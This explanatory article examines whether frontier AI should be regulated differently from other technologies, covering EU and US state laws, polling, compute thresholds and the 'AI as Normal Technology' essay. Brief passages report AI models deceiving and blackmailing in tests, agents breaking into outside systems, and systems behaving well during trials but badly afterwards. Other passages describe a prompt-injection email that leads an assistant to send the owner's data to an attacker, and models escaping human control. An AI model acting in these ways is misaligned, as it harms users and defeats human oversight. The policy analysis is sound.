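# Public and Expert Opinion on Whether Frontier AI Should Be Regulated Differently from Other Technologies

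## What it would mean to regulate frontier AI differently

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A general-purpose model (often called a "foundation model" in statutes) learns from a broad body of data and can then do many unrelated tasks, from drafting a contract to finding a flaw in a computer program. Since about 2023, legislators, researchers and companies have argued over whether such models need special rules. These rules would be legal duties that apply to a frontier model or its developer because of what the model can do, regardless of its use. The main alternative is light-touch regulation, which would rely mostly on existing law, liability and voluntary standards and add duties only where someone has shown a harm.

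Pollsters have often asked the public about versions of this dispute, and they usually report large majorities for regulation. How relevant those majorities are to frontier AI depends on which question people were asked.

### Three questions that run together

The debate involves three questions: whether AI needs regulation at all, whether the most capable models need their own rules, and whether those rules should be stricter than the rules for other technologies. A person can answer yes to any of these and no to the next. For instance, someone who wants tough limits on AI in hiring and medical diagnosis may see no reason to regulate the underlying model. That person supports use-based regulation, which covers applications such as lending but not the model itself.

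People who support special rules for frontier AI do not necessarily want strict ones. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, applies only to frontier developers, but an analysis published by the California Legislature described it as a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency.

How strict a rule is also depends on which technology it is compared with. A government safety review before release would be a drastic change for a software company but is routine for a drug company.

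### How the United States regulates the usual comparisons

Advocates and pollsters reach for the same few industries, and the rules in each work quite differently.

Medicines require pre-deployment approval, meaning that they must pass tests before release. A company files its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tries a new drug on people, then runs clinical trials that usually take years. The company bears the burden of proving to the FDA that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The FDA can add warnings or withdraw approval later.

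The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design, the factory's production system and each individual aircraft, and it licenses pilots and airlines separately. The manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking under the agency's authority. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents.

Nuclear plants face the heaviest regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the construction and operation of each plant, stations inspectors on site and can order a shutdown. Federal law also requires operators to carry insurance and, after a serious accident, to contribute to a common fund. In exchange, it caps their liability.

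Developers can release ordinary software without a government licence or approval. They are still subject to contract law, consumer-protection law against unfair or deceptive practices, and liability suits, although courts have disagreed on whether software counts as a "product" under liability law. Stricter rules apply to some uses. For example, the FDA reviews software in pacemakers, and the FAA reviews software in cockpits. The United States regulates AI the same way by default.

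The comparison with medicines is imperfect because the FDA judges a drug against the use its maker has named, while a general-purpose model has no single use to test it against. A reviewer would have to decide which dangers to look for and how thoroughly. This does not invalidate the comparison, but endorsing "review like new drugs" does not mean endorsing any particular test.

### The main design choices

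Legislators who want special rules for frontier AI have to decide whether to apply them to models, developers, or both. Rules for models usually rely on a compute threshold, a legal cut-off set by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This number is convenient because developers can estimate it before training ends, but it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Entity-based regulation instead applies to developers based on their size or spending. The American state laws combine the two approaches.

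When to intervene is a separate choice. Requiring approval before release can prevent irreversible harm, but it delays every product, including harmless ones. Liability after harm causes no delay, but it works only if victims can prove the cause and the company can pay. As a middle option, disclosure rules let developers release when they like but require them to publish their safety practices and report incidents.

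Standards may also be voluntary or mandatory, though the distinction is not always sharp. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) notes in its findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The statute made the practice mandatory. Large developers still write their own frameworks, but the state can penalise them for violating them.

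### Special rules enacted by December 2026

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates AI by how it is used. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the Act bans certain practices, including social scoring, and places its strictest obligations on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models regardless of their use.

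The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes that chapter's two tiers. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 operations, a hundred times more, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt at this tier.

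The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On August 29, 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests, some about safety and security, as Mondaq reported in *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission can therefore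 enforce the rules on models before most of the demanding rules on uses apply, even though the law is built mainly around uses.

Three American states have passed similar laws. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. New York originally defined large developers by compute but later amended its law to use revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. All three laws target "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack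 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The New York entry in the table is based on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois entry is based on *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

| Law | What triggers it | Main duties | Status in December 2026 | Source |
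|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Lower tier: about 10^23 operations. Systemic risk: above 10^25, or designation | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; for systemic risk also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Applies; fines possible since August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 | European Commission |
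| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 | California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours and an ownership disclosure | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate |
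| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |

None of these laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. California allows developers to publish the transparency report on the same day as the model. Penalties are small compared with the revenue at which the duties begin to apply. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These burdens are unusual for ordinary software but light compared with those on drug companies.

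The United States has no binding federal equivalent. On December 2, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists several bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which its Democratic co-author was still reworking at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Much of the argument in Congress concerns preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. "Floor preemption" displaces only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws so far have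 been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

### How to read a poll on AI regulation

A June 2026 survey is a good worked example because its sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, published the full questionnaire. The institute is an American advocacy group that favours stronger government oversight of advanced AI. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online over two days.

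The sample is limited to likely voters, who are only part of the adult population, and people who join web panels are not a random sample of either group. The reported margin of error covers only random sampling error, not any difference in opinion between panel members and everyone else.

For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error on a share p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is widest when opinion splits evenly, at 0.98/√n. For n = 1,007, that is about ±3.1 points, but the institute reported ±4.2. Solving for n with the reported margin gives (0.98/0.042)², or roughly 545. If the institute used the standard formula and the whole difference comes from weighting, its 1,007 interviews are about as precise as a simple random sample of 545 people.

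Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. The pollster weighted by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether respondents passed attention checks. This corrects known imbalances but makes the results less precise, because they depend more on fewer people. A common approximation of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight. If 500 people count once and another 500 count three times, the weights add up to 2,000 and their squares to 5,000, so the effective sample size is 4,000,000/5,000, or 800 instead of 1,000.

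Party breakdowns are even less precise. Republicans made up about a third of this sample. If weighting reduced their precision by the same proportion, their margin of error is around ±7 points, and the margin on a gap between Republicans and Democrats is around ±10. A difference of four or five points between the parties is therefore too small to highlight.

Poll sponsors, whether industry or safety groups, rarely need to falsify anything to get favorable results, because they choose the questions, their order and which results go into the press release. Readers can guard against this by checking the wording. In the June survey, 84% agreed that AI carries a serious risk of loss of control and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. The statement combines a factual claim with a demand and offers no opposing case, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements put to them.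 When the pollster asked about government testing of advanced models and gave an argument on each side, support was 59%. The two questions also differ in substance, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of wording, but the lower figure is the safer guide to support for an actual policy.

In a forced-choice question, respondents pick between stated alternatives instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one. This removes the pull towards agreement, but the result depends on the alternatives offered. The institute presented three options in pairs: no regulation of AI systems themselves, mandatory guardrails for the most advanced models, and a temporary ban on building anything more powerful.

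| Pair offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% |

An advocate could truthfully report that 63% of likely voters preferred a ban, but 21% did when guardrails were an option. The pairs also leave out the view that there should be rules on AI in hospitals and banks but none on the model. Under the "no regulation" option, users bear all responsibility for illegal activity, so respondents with this view had no matching answer and may well have picked guardrails. The 78% is good evidence that people want some regulation, but weaker evidence that they want special rules for frontier models.

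In the survey question that came closest to comparing AI with other technologies, respondents first heard that some officials favour a process similar to the review of new drugs. They then preferred formal safety review to light-touch oversight by 68% to 20%. Before answering, they had also heard a warning about red tape, but nothing about how long drug trials take.

Researchers sometimes run conjoint experiments, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. This lets the researchers estimate separately how each feature affects those choices.

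Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, regardless of which side they favour. A policy can have 70% support and change almost no votes. In the June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that is a forecast about politics in general. To measure salience, pollsters would ask respondents to rank AI against prices, health care or immigration, or to say whether it had changed their own vote.

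## The 2023 proposal to regulate frontier AI as a class of its own

In 2023, 24 researchers proposed what guardrails for the most advanced AI models might contain, three years before the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about such guardrails. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that the most capable models raise problems that rules on particular uses cannot fully handle. The group included academics, think-tank researchers and people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so part of the case for regulating frontier developers came from inside the industry. The paper stated at the outset that its authors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

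They defined a frontier model as a foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. They did not think that the models of 2023 had such capabilities yet, but they wanted rules in place before anyone had proof of danger.

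The definition leaves out narrow systems, even lethal ones. A company that builds a model to find toxic molecules knows what it is making, so more targeted laws can cover such models.

### Three problems with frontier models

Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. As developers train larger models on more data, the average error on the training task falls smoothly, but skill at a particular task can jump. Researchers had reported such jumps in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers disputed whether the jumps were real, but the argument does not depend entirely on the jumps. A general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all. Its abilities also grow after release, as users find better prompts, connect it to tools or fine-tune it (train it further on their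 own data).

Developers also struggle to make a released model safe. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send the owner's data to the attacker. Whether a request is harmful often depends on the setting. A model that can write a company newsletter can also write propaganda, and the developer usually cannot tell in advance which it will be used for.

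The last problem is that models spread. In 2023 the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of LLaMA, and users had posted them publicly within about a week. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. The proposal acknowledged that its examples of rapid copying were not necessarily typical.

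### The argument as premises and a conclusion

The authors did not number their premises, but the case can be set out in seven steps:

1. Future general-purpose models may be able to cause severe harm to the public.
2. Developers and regulators cannot reliably predict or detect the dangerous capabilities before release.
3. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release.
4. Models spread through open release, theft and imitation, and nobody can recall the copies.
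5. Rules on uses reach hospitals and banks but not criminals or hostile governments, and they come too late if someone steals a model before its release.
6. Companies will not protect the public well enough through self-regulation.
7. Only a few developers can afford to build such models, so the rules can be narrow.

Therefore, governments should place duties on those developers from training onwards, whatever customers later do with the model.

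The argument depends most on the premise about severe harm. Without it, a hidden capability would be an ordinary bug, and society tolerates many of those. The fifth premise rules out use-based regulation as a complete answer. The paper still supported such rules for other harms from AI and presented its proposal as an addition to them.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

The proposal has three parts. Experts from industry, government, academia and civil society would develop safety standards, regulators would be able to see more of what developers are doing, and some mechanism would make developers comply.

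The 2023 proposal included an initial set of standards. Developers would test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it reliably does what people intend, bring in outside experts, use the results to decide how to release the model, and reassess it as new information arrives. Under these standards, a chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant able to design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released, and its developer should consider deleting it. Risk would be judged by what a model adds to what is already available, so a model that repeats easily found instructions for a weapon would add little risk.

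Regulators would gain visibility into frontier AI development through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection. The options for ensuring compliance range from voluntary certification, to a regulator that can issue fines, to requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for cases where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate. They thought requiring licences for 2023 models could be excessive.

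The proposal also cited a survey of 51 experts, 98% of whom agreed that leading labs should assess risks before deployment. The same share supported outside audits and adversarial testing. Someone could think companies should do these things and still oppose a law requiring them.

The proposal itself acknowledges that regulation could slow useful innovation, concentrate power in the licensed companies, give governments a power they might abuse, or come under the influence of the industry it is meant to control. Supporters of light-touch regulation give these drawbacks more weight and doubt that frontier AI is so exceptionally dangerous.

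Governments have since enacted parts of the first two building blocks in the European and state laws, none of which requires a licence. Yet *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 policy blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, American developers need a kind of approval before deployment, without the published standards that were supposed to come first.

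### Medicines and nuclear power as arguments

Advocates compare frontier AI with medicines and nuclear power to show that governments already require people to get permission before starting dangerous activities. Anderljung and colleagues compared a licence to release a model with drug approval, and a licence to develop one with the rules for experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens. They also pointed to a January 2022 poll in which 52% supported FDA-style pre-approval of certain AI systems.

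How far the comparisons hold depends on the premise. The table applies four of them to the other industries.

| Premise | Ordinary software | Medicines | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm to the public is possible | Seldom from the program alone | Yes, mainly to patients | Yes |
| Dangers can stay hidden before release | Yes, as bugs in functions that someone designed | Yes, which is why trials exist | Partly; engineers know the main hazards |
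| People can defeat the safeguards | Yes | Partly; prescriptions limit access | Partly; guards and inspectors limit access |
| Copies spread beyond recall | Yes | No; someone must manufacture each dose | No; a plant stays where it is |

Ordinary software also has hidden flaws, faces determined attackers and can be copied for free. Frontier AI differs from it in the scale of the possible harm and in having abilities that nobody specifically designed. Those features make it resemble medicines and nuclear power, but it is easier to copy than either, which is the trait it shares most clearly with software.

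Testing a product before release matters more if nobody can withdraw it afterwards, so in that respect the case for testing a model whose weights will be public is stronger than the case for testing a drug. But enforcement is harder than it is for reactors, because a regulator can find a reactor more easily than a file containing a model's weights.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on enforcement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes AI versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and of the treaty that restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. Access to the latest AI chips could depend on taking part. Koonin (2026), writing for the Hoover Institution, replies that verification makes enforcement fundamentally different for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. He considers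 rules on domestic applications broadly feasible but distinguishes them from control of development at the global frontier. His objection applies mainly to international control, since a national government can still inspect a company in its own territory.

The comparison with medicines has another weakness. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe that a drug already on the market rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later. They think AI services are more like a bank's products, which can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. On this view, approval before release would not be enough even if the test were excellent, because the developer keeps changing the system and has to keep defending it against new attacks.

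### How the premises have fared since 2023

In 2023, the possibility of severe harm from frontier AI was mostly a forecast, but it has since gained support. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan judged that frontier companies had already released models that "may well have somewhat dangerous capabilities". Ball was a critic of compute thresholds who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, so this view was not limited to people who had long wanted regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan cited Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Opus 4 model and press coverage of the model's ability to deceive and blackmail, but noted that researchers disagree about whether experiments on deception predict behaviour outside the laboratory. In 2026, AI agents from leading developers broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. These incidents are evidence about real systems, though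 they fell far short of the catastrophes feared in the 2023 proposal.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) examined how well researchers had predicted specific abilities from a model's scale and found the record poor. Hooker, a computer scientist, co-wrote the 2023 proposal with 23 others. Her finding supports the proposal's reason for regulating, which is that capabilities are hard to predict, but it undermines the compute thresholds that legislators chose as their tool.

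Safeguards remain imperfect. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan listed essentially the same attacks as the 2023 group had and added the poisoning of training data. Capabilities have also continued to spread quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a model using a similar approach in January 2025.

Evidence on self-regulation is more partisan. ARI, which wants binding federal rules, contends that all three leading developers retreated from or found ways around their safety promises within two years. The California Legislature made a milder claim, finding that developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent.

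The premise that only a few developers matter is the one most likely to stop being true. It is still consistent with Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 count of five to ten relevant firms in the United States, but the price of computing keeps falling. The 2023 authors recognised that if millions of people could afford to build dangerous models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating uses and defending against attacks. Their proposal therefore works only while these models are expensive to build.

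*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, called a distinct legal category for the most advanced systems one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government had mostly agreed. They had not agreed on how to identify those systems.

### Is training compute a usable test?

A law needs a test that a developer can apply before it starts training. Anderljung and colleagues offered a threshold of 10^26 operations as one option in an appendix. This threshold is simple and objective, and a company that can pay for so much computing can probably pay for compliance. The researchers suggested lowering it by formula as algorithms improved, since developers would be able to achieve more with the same number of operations. None of the definitions they considered seemed fully satisfactory to them.

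Hooker objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Better data and training methods let developers get more from less compute. She points out that Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Known harms such as toxic text and leaks of private data occur in models trained with far less compute than the legal thresholds. None of the policies she examined justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

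Her examples are slightly weaker than they look, because they compare models by parameters, while the laws count computing operations. A small model trained on a lot of data can use as much compute as a large one trained on little, so her examples are more direct evidence that size is a poor guide to performance than that compute is. Her complaint that the numbers are arbitrary is better supported. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them specify a level of training compute to prohibit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference.

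Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that the threshold is meant to be an initial filter. It selects models for further evaluation, which then determines what precautions they need. They agree with Hooker that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's error, lower error tends to make it more capable, and greater capability tends to bring more risk, but each link is imperfect.

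Such a chain weakens with each link. Nobody has measured these correlations for catastrophic risk, but suppose the three links have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and each quantity depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In a linear model, the correlation between compute and risk is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.43. A correlation of that size could help a regulator decide where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for banning a product.

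Heim and Koessler defend compute as a measure because better ones are available only later. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before release. Compute can be estimated in advance, is easy to calculate and rises with the developer's budget. Companies that rent out computing power could in principle verify it without seeing the model, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it examined rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

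Using the threshold as a filter handles false alarms well. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer does some testing and the regulator takes no further action. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar case for requirements such as registration, which impose little burden and let the government know what is being built. Missed models are a harder problem, because a dangerous model below the threshold would not get the evaluation meant to catch it.

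Training-compute thresholds have become more likely to miss capable models since the spread of models like o1, which improve when given more inference compute, the operations used to answer a question after training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected that improvements made after the main training run would not let models skip several generations of scaling. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how o1-mini, a small version of o1, then outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 when the system can sample repeatedly or reason for longer. It also finds that no existing threshold regime imposes a duty tied to inference.

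Defenders of compute thresholds can still cite Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which argued when GPT-4 was current that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. A high threshold may therefore catch the best model of each generation but miss smaller ones that perform almost as well.

Over time, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed 10^25. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts to each year's models, and combine it with an index of several measures. That would keep the number of models covered small, but a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend partly on what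 its competitors released.

### Two models on either side of 10^26

A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. In a hypothetical example, two companies, each with more than $500 million in revenue, train models with 500 billion parameters. One trains Model A on 32 trillion tokens, and the other trains Model B on 35 trillion. Neither company has trained anything larger.

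| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.6 × 10^25 operations | 1.05 × 10^26 operations |
| Computing cost at $70 million per 10^26 | About $67 million | About $74 million |
| Above 10^26, counting the main run only | No | Yes |
| Total if later training is 10% of all training | 1.07 × 10^26 | 1.17 × 10^26 |
| Above 10^26, counting all training | Yes | Yes |
| Above the EU's 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

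The cost figure is Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate for the main run, and it excludes staff and experiments. They recommend counting only that run, because developers and their customers may fine-tune a model many times. If only the main run counted, Model B's developer would have to publish a safety framework and Model A's would not, although the models differ by about 9% in training data. The American state laws also count later fine-tuning, so enough of it would make Model A exceed the threshold too. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates that such training already took 10% to 20% of the total in 2025. The European threshold covers both models whether or not fine-tuning is counted.

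Suppose Model A solves a certain kind of hard problem on 10% of attempts, and Model B, which had more training, on 15%. If software can recognise a correct answer, Model A's chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, compared with 15% for Model B in a single attempt. Model B's extra training still helps, because its chance with 20 attempts is about 96%. But in this example the number of attempts makes far more difference than the extra training, and only training counts towards the threshold.

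Any cut-off treats similar cases differently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group on frontier models, accepts this because most risks vary continuously while legal boundaries do not. How much the difference matters depends on what the law requires of models above the line. If they only have to publish a document, exempting Model A is a modest loss. The difference would be much harder to justify if Model B had to spend a year seeking a licence while Model A went on sale immediately.

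### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies at the frontier instead of deciding which models are dangerous enough to regulate. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods. If both companies in the example spent that much, the rules would cover them without anyone having to determine how many operations went into Model A.

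Entity-based regulation solves a measurement problem that was likely to get worse. Developers use models to generate training data, restart failed runs and increasingly automate parts of their own research. A compute rule has to specify which of those operations count, and may also have to define when an updated model becomes a new one. Under an entity-based rule, a company could report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any of its systems, regardless of what it calls them.

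Entity-based regulation can also cover risks that do not come from one model's properties, because its duties apply to the whole company. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or run a powerful model internally without ever releasing it. Hundreds of small models working together might be dangerous even if none crosses a threshold.

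The two authors reject use-based regulation as the main approach for reasons similar to the 2023 group's. They argue that a customer can do little about a deceptive tendency that arose in training. They add that rules on uses can be the heavier burden. Under Texas's proposed HB 1709, a firm that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment because an algorithm helped decide who saw the advertisement. This is a serious objection to the assumption that use-based rules are always lighter, although a legislature could write a narrower bill.

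A spending trigger determines which companies are covered but not what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe duties ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, but they endorse only some form of transparency. An article in Lawfare describes one way to set the duties, through a self-regulatory body that would be supervised by the government and whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. According to the article, the executive branch is considering such a body. Critics of the idea expect either that the industry would capture the body or that its rules would be stifling.

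Companies might also split their spending between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. The paper argues that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few companies. The revenue test in the state laws could miss a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet, but a test based on research spending would catch it.

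The more serious gap is that a rule for the biggest spenders would not cover a developer that reproduces last year's dangerous model for less. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer. They think the leading companies would still need special oversight if capabilities spread this way, because the newest risks would tend to appear at those companies first. For everyone else, they discuss strict controls on using and possessing powerful models, which could threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They are more confident about large public investment to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

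## "AI as Normal Technology" and the case for light-touch rules

The 2023 proposal would place duties on developers from training onwards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that most of AI's benefits and dangers appear later, when people use a model. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies, and that institutions will shape its effects as they did those of earlier technologies. The paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. It presents this as a worldview and the most typical outcome, not as a certainty.

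### Why they expect AI to spread slowly

"AI as Normal Technology" separates three stages of "AI progress" that are often discussed as one. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies then build applications with those methods, and people and organisations decide whether to adopt the applications. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden improvement in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

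Safety is one of the limits on how fast AI is adopted. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators such as the FDA slow adoption further.

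Organisations also have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. Much of what a firm knows is not written down, so developers cannot simply feed it to a model.

The early figures fit this account. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A year later the share of hours was 5.7%, according to research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis reported in The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026). If the two figures are comparable, the share grew by at least 60% in a year but was still small. Both figures predate the AI agents of 2026, so they can't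 show how fast AI will spread from now on.

### Resilience instead of limits on who may hold a model

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download). They expect such policies to fail because the techniques are widely known, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. Concentrating AI in a few companies also means that a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many Microsoft Windows machines.

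"AI as Normal Technology" recommends focusing on resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep working. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends a fake message to steal a password. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, and a thief can split the job into requests that each look innocent. So the main defences have to be email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, the focus would be on controlling dangerous materials and equipment.

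The phishing example is weaker for models that a developer runs on its own servers. The model may be given only one email, but the developer can review all of an account's requests and close the account. This monitoring does not work once a criminal has downloaded the weights.

The deeper disagreement is about how AI capability leads to power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can still prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, because an organisation will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones. Critics worry about a system that behaves well during those trials and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but treat this as an engineering problem on which defenders have an advantage,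 since they can examine the system's internals. That advantage depends on developers learning to interpret those internals well enough and soon enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restricting people based on forecasts. They argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary by orders of magnitude and have no reliable basis, and that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecast is right. But leaving models unrestricted also relies on a forecast, and they concede that promoting open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

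### What they would regulate

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments "can and must" regulate new high-consequence uses as they arise, and gives the example of the automatic trading halts that regulators introduced after the stock-market "Flash Crash" of 2010. It expects companies to race to cut corners on safety where others would bear the harm, and argues that regulation can end such races. Its model of light-touch regulation is the American approach to self-driving cars, which included the threat of losing a licence, as Cruise, one of the leading companies, did.

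"AI as Normal Technology" also criticizes some use-based regulation. It argues that laws labelling all AI used in insurance or hiring "high-risk" ignore the difference between a program that rejects an applicant and one that reads scanned forms.

"AI as Normal Technology" supports transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 consists largely of such measures, so although the essay makes a strong case against licensing frontier models, it offers little support for opposing existing state laws.

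In a Jotwell review, a legal scholar also points out that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Treating AI like other technologies does not have to mean treating it leniently. Alexander Pascal, the director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, would regulate AI like any other technology and thinks governments should not passively accept it as inevitable (interviewed in Farrar, 2026, *Harvard Expert*).

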